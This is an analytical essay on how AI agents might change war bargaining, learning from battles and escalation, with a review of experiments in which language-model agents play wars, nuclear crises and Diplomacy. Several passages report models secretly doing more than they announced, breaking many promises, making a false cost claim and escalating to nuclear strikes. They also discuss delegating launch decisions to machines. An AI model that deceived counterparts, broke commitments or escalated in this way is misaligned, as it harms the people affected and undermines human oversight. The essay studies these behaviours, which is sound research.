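Two sides may not need to be this sure to settle. In the running example, a single victory for B at even odds is enough to make A offer 60. But a small advantage in battle is hard to detect and can still decide a war. Suppose the sides fight over a row of forts, as in Smith and Stam's model, and each has ten to lose. A side that wins 55 percent of battles wins the war 88 percent of the time, after about 76 battles on average. A war to the finish would end before A reached odds of 19 to 1.

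Quicker battles don't change the number of battles the sides need. If p is 0.7, they need nine, which take nine days instead of nine weeks if each battle lasts a day instead of a week. The war is a seventh as long and seven times as intense, so its total harm is the same. Quicker offers, however, can nearly eliminate the fighting when only the costs of fighting are secret.

More informative battles are a clearer gain. If better records of why each side won or lost made every battle as revealing as one with p = 0.9, two battles would reveal as much as nine do now. The war's length and total harm would fall by more than three quarters, and its intensity would stay the same. This holds on average and over many battles, but Fey showed that one or a few true results can still make a settlement less likely.

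Faster inference shortens the time between getting the evidence and acting on it. Suppose A fights one battle a week, needs nine battles to get enough evidence to settle, and then takes three months to accept that evidence. The war lasts 22 weeks. An AI agent that drew the conclusion within a day would end the war after nine weeks and prevent more than half of the harm, but only if A's government believed the agent. A would still have to fight the nine battles, because faster inference doesn't give the agent more evidence.

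The opponent may also respond by distorting the evidence. Gerald McMahon, in the Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy*, suggests that leaders who expect AI to predict them may add noise to public information, or accept short-term losses to surprise an opponent. Suppose a weak B commits its reserves to the battles that A is watching, and wins 40 percent of them instead of 30. Even if A knows that a weak B would do this, A now needs about 16 battles instead of nine to recognise a strong B that wins 70 percent. *AI prediction services and risks of war* cites a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states that begin with no secrets choose to create some, for instance by arming unpredictably.

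Even when both sides learn well from the fighting, the last battles may be the fiercest. Slantchev points out that the terms of a settlement depend partly on where the armies stand when the sides reach it. If both agents expected a settlement soon, they would therefore have reason to fight hard for the last few objectives.

### Choosing how violent to be

Commanders can also choose the size of a battle. When p is close to one half, the growth in log-odds is roughly 8(p − 1/2)², so doubling the gap between p and one half makes a battle about four times as informative. A larger battle does more harm, and whether the extra information justifies that harm depends on how much the larger battle widens the gap.

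The table is only an illustration. It assumes one battle a week, with 1,000 deaths in a small battle and 2,000 in one twice the size.

| | p | Weeks to reach 19 to 1 | Deaths per week | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small battles | 0.55 | 147 | 1,000 | 147,000 |
| Double size, gap doubles | 0.60 | 36 | 2,000 | 72,000 |
| Double size, gap grows by √2 | 0.571 | 73 | 2,000 | 146,000 |
| Double size, gap unchanged | 0.55 | 147 | 2,000 | 294,000 |

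If doubling the size of each battle doubles the gap, the war is a quarter as long, twice as intense and half as deadly, so two sides that cared only about total harm would prefer a short, violent war. If the gap grows only by a factor of the square root of two, the war is shorter but total harm is the same. If the gap grows more slowly than that, smaller battles do less total harm.

The square root is the natural assumption when a large battle consists of many separate small fights, because luck averages out at that rate. The gap would double only if the large battle tested something that small ones can't, such as whether B can supply and coordinate a whole army. If the same luck decides every fight, such as the weather over the entire front, a larger battle adds harm and very little information. A commander who wanted to fight violently in order to learn would have to know which case applied,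 which would be hard early in a war.

The illustration also assumes that intensity stays where the commanders set it. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, give reasons to doubt this. For wars from 1946 to 2008, they divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's. A war's length explains little about how deadly it becomes. The conflict between Ethiopia and the Oromo Liberation Front had lasted 25 years by 2008 and killed about 650 people, while the Chinese civil war killed over a million in the four years from 1946. The largest wars became large by escalating. In any further year of fighting, deaths have about a 10 percent chance of roughly doubling and about a 1 percent chance of rising tenfold or more.

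Year-to-year falls in violence are about as likely as rises of the same size. Clauset and colleagues count this against the informational account, arguing that conflicts should tend to calm down if fighting reduces uncertainty. I don't think the evidence counts for much here, because a war drops out of the comparison once it ends, including when both sides have learned enough to settle. The figures are also yearly, so they can't show what happened within a three-month war. For wars between states, there are only 97 year-to-year comparisons, from 18 wars.

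Clauset and colleagues' results are more troubling for anyone planning a violent opening. Large civil wars in their data tend to become less intense, but large wars between states do not. Their simulations also match the largest interstate wars best when intensity can change twice a year instead of once. If machines allowed more rounds of escalation in the same period, very large wars would become more likely, unless wars shortened in proportion and the number of rounds stayed the same.

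More violent fighting hasn't reliably made wars shorter either. Ramos-Mercado found that wars lasted longer after 1914, and estimates that each army suffered 40 to 78 more casualties a day than before. Much else changed after 1914, so this doesn't show that the more intense fighting prolonged the wars.

### When tactics change faster than battles can teach

All of this assumes that the stronger side stays stronger. Suppose instead that between battles there is a chance h that a new tactic or weapon reverses the advantage, and A can't see when this happens. Then however many battles A has watched, it can never be more than 1 − h sure which side will be stronger in the next one. If h is 1 in 20, A's confidence stays below 95%, or odds of 19 to 1.

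This can help the two sides agree. If h is one in twenty and A is 95 percent sure it has the advantage today, it should be only 66 percent sure of having it ten battles from now, and close to 50 percent sure for battles much later than that. Two sides that reasoned this way could settle on roughly equal terms without finding out who was stronger. But each side knows what its own engineers are working on and not what the other's are, so each may expect to adapt faster. Past battles do little to resolve that disagreement because it is about the future.

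The best recent evidence on the pace of adaptation comes from drones in the war in Ukraine. Phachulia's *Innovation Under Fire* (2026) reports that development cycles that would normally take years have shrunk there to weeks or even days. The drone analyst Samuel Bendett, cited by the European security think tank CEPA, estimates that both sides develop new drones, and defences against them, on a cycle of two weeks to three months. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how engineers try improvised changes to Russia's Geran attack drones in combat, mass-produce the ones that work and drop the rest, all within weeks. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, which draws on a visit in October 2025, describes an "adaptation spiral" that extends to long-range strikes, information operations and industrial production.

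If there is one informative battle a week and a cycle lasts two weeks to three months, two to thirteen battles take place before the tactics change. That is enough to identify a side that wins 70 percent of its battles only if the cycle is close to three months, and it is never enough to identify one that wins 55 percent. So the ratio between the pace of fighting and the pace of adaptation matters more than either pace alone. AI agents that sped up battles but not innovation would let each side learn more before the evidence went out of date, while agents that mainly sped up innovation would let each side learn less. Software needs no factory, so agents fighting over computer networks might adapt faster than drone makers do, but the figures above don't measure that.

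Fast adaptation also shifts power. According to Horowitz's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Ukraine's innovations reversed recent Russian gains in 2026. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* also says Ukraine has regained the advantage in drones, but predicts that Ukraine's current way of fighting will work only until Russia's innovation cycle catches up.

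A temporary advantage can be a reason to fight even when neither side has a secret. Suppose A would win with probability 0.65 this month, but with probability 0.4 next month, once B has copied A's new drone. The prize is worth 100, and war costs each side 10. Fighting now is worth 55 to A. B can agree today to let A keep 65, but it can reopen the question next month, when A would get no more than 50, so A fights now. As with Fearon's gunslingers, A has a reason to fight now when the drop in its chance of winning (here 0.25) is larger than the two sides' combined costs as a share of the prize (here 0.2).

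The war in Ukraine has lasted more than four years, so rapid adaptation doesn't guarantee a short war. Adaptation may not have prolonged it, since distrust of the other side's promises would be enough to explain its length. There are also signs that the fighting has grown more intense. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. These figures are only a rough measure of intensity, because a drone may replace an artillery shell and many drones miss.

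### Learning one's own strength in secret

AI agents could also speed up learning before a war by testing a state's forces in exercises and simulations that its rivals never see. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models two sides, A and B, neither of which knows at the start how strong B is. B can spend resources to learn its strength before A makes a final offer, and A can't see whether B has found out. The paper's examples include the Zapad exercises of 1999, which Russia held partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be.

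Suppose B's chance of winning could be anything from 0.35 to 0.65, with every value equally likely, and war costs each side 10. If B doesn't know its strength, it expects 40 from war, so if A is sure that B doesn't know, it offers exactly 40. That offer gives B the strongest possible reason to find out. B is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so almost any news would decide its choice, and knowing its strength is worth 3.75 to it on average. If A is instead sure that B has found out, it offers 45 to lower the risk of refusal, and the knowledge is then worth only about 1.7 to B.

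When the cost of learning is between those two figures, neither situation is stable. B learns only some of the time, A can't tell whether B has learned, and A offers between 40 and 45.

| What it costs B to learn | Chance that B learns | A's offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.7 | 100% | 45 | 33% |
| 3 | 90% | 42 | 40% |
| Just under 3.75 | 86% | Just over 40 | 43% |
| More than 3.75 | 0% | 40 | None |

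War is most likely when learning has a moderate cost, even though B learns less often than it would at a low cost. B finds costly learning worthwhile only when the offer is low, and low offers cause more wars than the reduction in learning prevents.

When A is very uncertain about B's strength, a moderate cost of learning is still the most dangerous, but only barely. If B's chance of winning could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, A's best offer to an informed B is 30, lower than the 40 it would offer an ignorant one. A sometimes offers 30 to a B that hasn't learned its strength, and B refuses, though it might have accepted if it had learned. The risk of war is 67 percent when learning costs little, peaks at 68 percent when it costs B just over 3.3, and falls to 48 percent as the cost nears 7.5, where the risk drops to zero.

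If AI reduced the cost of such tests from prohibitive to trivial, the risk of war in the first example would jump from zero to 43 percent and then fall to 33 percent. It would not return to zero, because only B would know the results. This assumes that A makes a single final offer and that B's tests stay secret. If A could watch the tests, both sides would know B's strength and could settle. Gibilisco and colleagues cite a study by Tchaouchev of fifteenth-century gunpowder artillery that fits this distinction between secret and visible tests. Early uncertainty about what cannons could do fuelled conflict, and later demonstrations in battle, which everyone could see, reduced it.

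Gibilisco and colleagues also find that, in their model, more initial uncertainty about who would win never makes war less likely. More uncertainty can make war less likely when it is mainly about B's costs, provided that the uncertainty is large and learning has a moderate cost. B would refuse a low offer if it learned nothing more, but greater uncertainty may lead it to investigate and find that it should accept.

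### Fighting at machine speed

Speed can also lead to war before there is any fighting to learn from. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), most wars between language models began in the first period. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that aggressors have often started wars because they expected a quick and fairly easy victory, frequently through a new technology.

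Such an expectation can be dangerous even when it is correct, because smaller losses from war narrow the bargaining range. If each side's loss from fighting in the running example falls from 10 to 3, A gambles on the low offer when it thinks the chance that B is weak is above 13 percent, rather than 33 percent. If A puts that chance at 20 percent, it would previously have kept the peace, but now it accepts an 80 percent chance of war, and the average combined loss rises from 0 to 4.8. At even odds, A would have gambled anyway, and the average combined loss falls from 10 to 3. Shorter wars therefore reduce total harm between opponents who were already likely to fight, but increase it between those whom the larger losses had deterred.

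Quick settlements can also weaken deterrence. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, the threat of a long war prevents surprise attacks, and agents that could settle faster might make that threat less credible.

Speed may also increase the advantage of striking first. In the earlier example of two equally matched sides, where war cost each side 15 and the first to attack won with probability 0.6, A attacked if it thought B was more than 20% likely to attack. If faster weapons raise 0.6 to 0.65, attacking first is worth 50, the same as peace, so A attacks if it has any suspicion that B will. Above 0.65, A attacks even if it trusts B completely.

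Altmann and Sauer wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that researchers had paid little attention to how such weapons might affect peace, though the literature has grown since. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that war might become too fast for humans to follow, though this could take several decades. In Rodriguez's summary of the interview, militaries don't necessarily want to remove people from decisions, but competition pushes them towards it. As an example of the human judgment that could be lost, Scharre cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a warning of five incoming American missiles as a malfunction because he thought a real attack would be much larger.

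Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives arguments on both sides of this question for nuclear powers. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision may delegate authority to launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch on warning. They may also trust a machine too much, especially when the technology is new and its reputation exceeds its performance. But militaries want weapons that work and leaders want to control escalation, so they have good reasons not to automate these decisions. Quicker detection of a missile launch could also give a leader more time to think. Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the matter, but he expects countries to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. In NTI's *Risky Business*, he adds that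 fighting at machine speed can speed up a country's defeat as well as its victory.

The effect of quick battles on total harm also depends on how quickly the sides can stop. Suppose two AI agents fight a battle every minute and learn enough to settle after nine battles, but a government needs a day to approve the settlement. If the agents keep fighting while they wait, they fight more than 1,400 further battles without either side learning anything useful, and these battles cause nearly all of the harm. An agent with authority to settle would avoid this, but its government would have to accept terms that nobody had reviewed.

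An automatic pause after a set number of battles would give people time to decide, if each side could verify that the other had stopped. It might also slow concessions, as pauses do in Ramos-Mercado's model, though this should matter less if both sides want a settlement and are only waiting for approval. Horowitz proposes a more modest measure, an agreement modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, so that an accident would be less likely to look like an attack.

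## How language-model agents fight and settle in experiments

Most of today's AI agents are built on language models, and researchers have begun to have them play the sides in simulated wars, crises and negotiations. Each agent acts for a fictional state, company or player and gets its goal from written instructions, called the prompt. The results are therefore relevant to systems that act for states or firms, but hardly at all to future systems with goals of their own.

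If language-model agents behaved as the bargaining models assume, they would revise their estimates after a battle, settle before one side collapsed, and keep the settlement if they gained nothing by breaking it. Early experiments mostly tested something simpler, whether language models escalate. WarAgent (2023) used language models to simulate the two world wars, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and diplomatic decisions for nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, though they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

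### Attacks in the first period

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* reports 320 games between copies of the same model. In each period, the agents simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing. If any agent attacks, the game counts as a war and ends. The prompt ranks attacking while the other does nothing as the best outcome for each agent, followed by peace, then both attacking, and finally doing nothing while the other attacks.

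The agents face the same incentives as Fearon's gunslingers. Neither has a secret strength, and the first attack ends the game, so they cannot learn from a battle or negotiate after one. When the game continues to another period, each agent learns only that the other held back.

The games lasted at most ten periods, but the agents knew this in only one of four versions. Each of the four models played each version 20 times.

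| Share of games that ended in war | Two agents, length unknown | Three agents, length unknown | Two agents, length known | Two agents with public messages, length unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

Across the four versions, GPT-5 went to war in 96.3 percent of its games and Sonnet in 32.5 percent. The versions in which Sonnet had no wars don't prove that it would never go to war, because a model that attacked in one game out of eight would still get through 20 games without a war about 7 percent of the time.

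When the agents knew how long the game would last, every game ended in war, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period. Gemini's written reasoning follows the textbook argument. In the last period an agent has nothing to lose by attacking, so both will attack then. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same logic applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

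Letting agents send messages reduced the number of wars from 52 in 80 games to 34. The whole difference arose in the first period, when 33 games ended in war instead of 51. Agents could read each other's messages only in later periods, so the messages did not prevent these wars by conveying information. The mention of a public channel in the prompt probably changed how the models interpreted the game.

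The models may also differ partly because they interpreted the game differently. The prompt doesn't say whether an agent collects the reward for peace once or in every period. GPT-5 argued that attacking guarantees it will avoid the worst outcome, which is sound if the reward comes once. Sonnet wrote that an attack would cut off "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes", which is sound if the rewards add up. The war rates therefore don't show which model would attack more often if both had understood the game the same way.

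### Signals, threats and concessions in nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a richer experiment in which agents could fight for many turns. In each of 21 crises, two agents, drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led opposing nuclear-armed states. Each pair of different models met six times, and each model played itself once, for 329 turns in all. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

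The models chose from 30 actions, described in words. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to where they had stood before the crisis. The other 21 ranged from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack on the opponent's cities. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game.

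Claude did roughly what it had announced on 72 percent of turns, GPT-5.2 on 75 percent, and Gemini on 50 percent. Claude did what it had announced on 84 percent of its low-level actions, but went further than it said it would on 70 percent of its middle-level actions and 60 percent of its high-level ones. Each model could see its opponent's announcements and actions from the last five turns, and serious deceptions from further back, but Payne found that Claude's opponents did not adapt.

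The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent became less aggressive on the next turn after 27 percent of them. We would need to know how often opponents eased off without being threatened to judge that figure. But the threats seem to have worked about equally well whoever made them. Opponents eased off after 29 percent of Claude's threats and 27 percent of GPT-5.2's, though GPT-5.2 made seven times as many and often failed to follow through.

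No model chose any of the eight concessions. The closest they came was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, in about 7 percent of decisions. They backed down only by using less force. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for the models to learn than giving in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules offer a simpler explanation. A side that proposed a ceasefire while its opponent kept attacking would have lost more ground than if it had fought. No rule allowed the two sides to end the game by agreeing on a division of the territory, so there was no bargaining range. The prompts also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, three allies had said they would reconsider their security commitments if the model's state backed down. The experiment shows that the models did not concede when conceding brought losses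 and no gains, as most theories would predict.

### Deadlines and reputations

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though six of them ended well before the deadline. Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in that direction would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. But the scenarios with deadlines also described higher stakes, and in one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

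In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for most of the first 18 turns. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional attack. On turn 19, the next to last, it chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. Gemini had just forecast a conventional offensive, because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it announced.

Gemini's conclusion was reasonable, but it rested on evidence from a different situation. An opponent's restraint with many turns left shows little about what it will do when it is losing and almost out of time. In the bargaining models, B's type stays fixed, so whatever A learns from a refusal or battle remains true later. GPT-5.2's willingness to use force, by contrast, apparently depended on how much time was left.

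In Payne's simulation, an aggressive nuclear action could also accidentally become more aggressive, and only the side that took it knew this was an accident. On turn 19, such an accident turned GPT-5.2's strikes into an all-out nuclear attack. Payne says the same thing happened to GPT-5.2 in one other game, and that only Gemini ever deliberately chose all-out nuclear war.

In Spier's model of lawsuits, many cases settle just before trial, which is possible because the parties can still make a deal on the last day. In one of Payne's scenarios, the side with more territory after 15 turns won everything, so the losing side's only option on the last turn was a final attack. Whether a deadline leads AI agents to settle or fight may therefore depend mainly on whether they have the authority to divide the prize beforehand.

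Games between copies of the same model varied as much as the other games. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and their game was over by turn 7, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without using any. Identical agents should rarely fight out of mutual optimism, but they can still fight for other reasons. Payne ran only one such game for each model.

### What happens when a settlement is possible

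*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) let agents make peace during a war. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played 54 matches on a small map that hid most of the opponent's forces. A side could win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or by being the only one to launch a nuclear weapon. It could also offer a three-turn ceasefire or a permanent peace, or demand surrender. The models accepted 3 of 46 ceasefire offers, 1 of 14 peace offers and 3 of 59 demands for surrender.

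The scoring favoured war, which may explain this apparent failure to bargain. A win was worth 3 points, a loss nothing, and peace 1 point to each side. At even odds, fighting was worth 1.5 points on average. A side would gain by making peace only if its chance of winning was below one in three, and both sides' chances can be that low only if more than a third of matches end without a winner. In the bargaining model, war destroys part of the prize, but here peace reduced the total from 3 points to 2.

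Surrender earned half a point, so an agent with less than a one in six chance of winning should have surrendered. Some of the 56 refused demands may have been bluffs by a side that wasn't far ahead, so the number of mistaken refusals is unknown. Ricci's prompt may also have discouraged settlement. It named nuclear and military victory in its opening sentence and mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw.

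In commercial bargaining, language models seem to settle more readily. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, cites research in which they were more inclined to agree than people, which wasted less of the possible gain but could lead to less equal deals. It also cites evidence that buyer agents did better than supplier agents by anchoring, which means opening with a figure that pulls the other side's idea of a fair price towards it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) notes that people are susceptible to anchoring too. In the theory, an opening offer should change A's mind only through what it reveals about B. An agent that responds to the number itself will concede too much to an opponent that opens with a high demand.

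More information can also make agents demand more. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and other models bargain as buyers and sellers. When two copies of the same model had full information, 17 of 30 negotiations included a final offer, and the demand went up in 13 of those 17. When they had only coarse information, 5 of 30 included a final offer, and the demand went up in 2 of those 5. Negotiations between different models showed the same pattern. An agent that knows the other side's limit can see how much more to ask for, as A does in the running example once it knows that B is weak. When the agents knew least, one negotiation contained a false claim about costs, the kind of misrepresentation Fearon expects from a side with private information.

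### Whether agents keep their promises

The best evidence on promises comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate in private and then issue their orders at once. Players don't have to keep their promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) examined eight games for each of four models, with the model always playing France. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages, and another checked them against France's next orders. The share of broken promises ranged from 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 percent for Kimi-K2.

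Models broke 10 to 30 percent of their promises to stay neutral, but 66 to 76 percent of their promises to support another player's units. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep the promises they lose least by keeping. Incompetence may explain part of the difference, because a failure to act counted as a broken promise. Between 6 and 14 percent of orders broke the rules of the game, and support orders were especially likely to be invalid. A player whose ally fails to help can't tell whether the ally betrayed it or made a mistake, and either possibility gives an opponent reason to doubt a settlement.

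Agreements may also restrain some models. In a separate test, Kimi-K2 and OpenAI's o3 scored about the same when the players could negotiate, but o3 did clearly better when nobody could talk. Duffy and colleagues think that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, agents with a public channel often pledged restraint, and GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance. Among games that stayed peaceful through the first period, 46 of the 47 with messages and 28 of the 29 without them stayed peaceful to the end, so the peace can't be attributed to the pledges.

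The experiments barely test the commitment problem, which matters most for long wars, because none of these agreements was a peace settlement that one side would later gain by breaking. Payne's games had no settlements to keep, and only one of Ricci's matches ended in peace.

### Whether agents learn from battles

None of these experiments measures how an agent's estimate of its own chances changes after a battle. Payne's models received an assessment of both sides' forces every turn, so they had more to learn about the opponent's resolve than about its strength. In Diplomacy every unit is equally strong, all positions are visible and luck plays no part. Ricci's game did hide the opponent's forces, but each turn a model saw only the current map, the results of the previous turn and a record of past messages, so it could not add up the evidence from a long run of battles, as A does in the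 models of war. It also had trouble keeping track of the current position, since errors about hidden or changed parts of the map caused about 58 percent of illegal moves.

The running example would provide a direct test. Suppose an agent plays A and must make one final offer after a single battle, whose result doesn't change the odds in the larger war. In some games B's secret is its strength, and A initially thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak. In others the secret is B's cost of war, either 10 or 30, and A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is 30.

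| What A doesn't know | A's best offer with no battle | After B wins the battle | After B loses the battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's strength | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| B's cost of war | 20 | 20 | 20 |

An agent that learned as the theory assumes would raise its offer after a defeat only when B's strength was the secret. An agent that raised its offer in both conditions would be reacting to the defeat itself, and an agent that never raised it would be ignoring the battle. About a hundred games in each condition would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 50 percent from one of 70 percent.

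In the same game, the researcher could let A make a new offer after every round, to see whether agents stop fighting as soon as a refusal has revealed B's type. To test promises, the researcher could let either side launch a surprise attack after a settlement that splits the prize equally. With the gunslingers' odds, a rational agent would break the agreement. If the attacker won with probability 0.55 instead, the attack would be worth only 45, less than half the prize, so the agent would keep the agreement.

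### Prompts, roles and training data

An agent's behaviour can change a great deal with the wording of its instructions. In Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay where they were 59 percent of the time. That fell to 24 percent after the researchers rewrote the prompt to praise attack and disparage holding. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed what models decided. It also cites a study that found some models much less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

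Role-play also makes the results harder to interpret. Payne's prompt described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and given to dramatic gestures, so when Gemini wrote in that role that its unpredictability was a tool, it may only have been playing the part. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently when given the same descriptions, and that GPT-5.2 never used unpredictability as a strategy. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how any of them would act if its choices had real consequences.

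Agreement with theory is hard to interpret because language models are trained on Schelling, the literature on nuclear strategy and textbook accounts of games with a known end. When Gemini reasons backwards from the tenth period, it may be applying an argument that appears many times in its training data. Researchers could reduce the problem by keeping the payoffs the same and changing the story, for instance by describing the game once as a war and once as a dispute over a machine. Any difference in the models' choices would then suggest that the story influences what they choose.

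A state could adjust its agents with further training and instructions, so the war rates in these experiments don't predict what its systems would do. The sensitivity to wording is more likely to carry over, and it would weaken one of the main ways opponents learn about each other. In the bargaining models, A infers from a refusal that B is probably strong. If B's agent might refuse because of a phrase in its instructions, A learns less from the refusal and may have to fight longer to find out the same thing.
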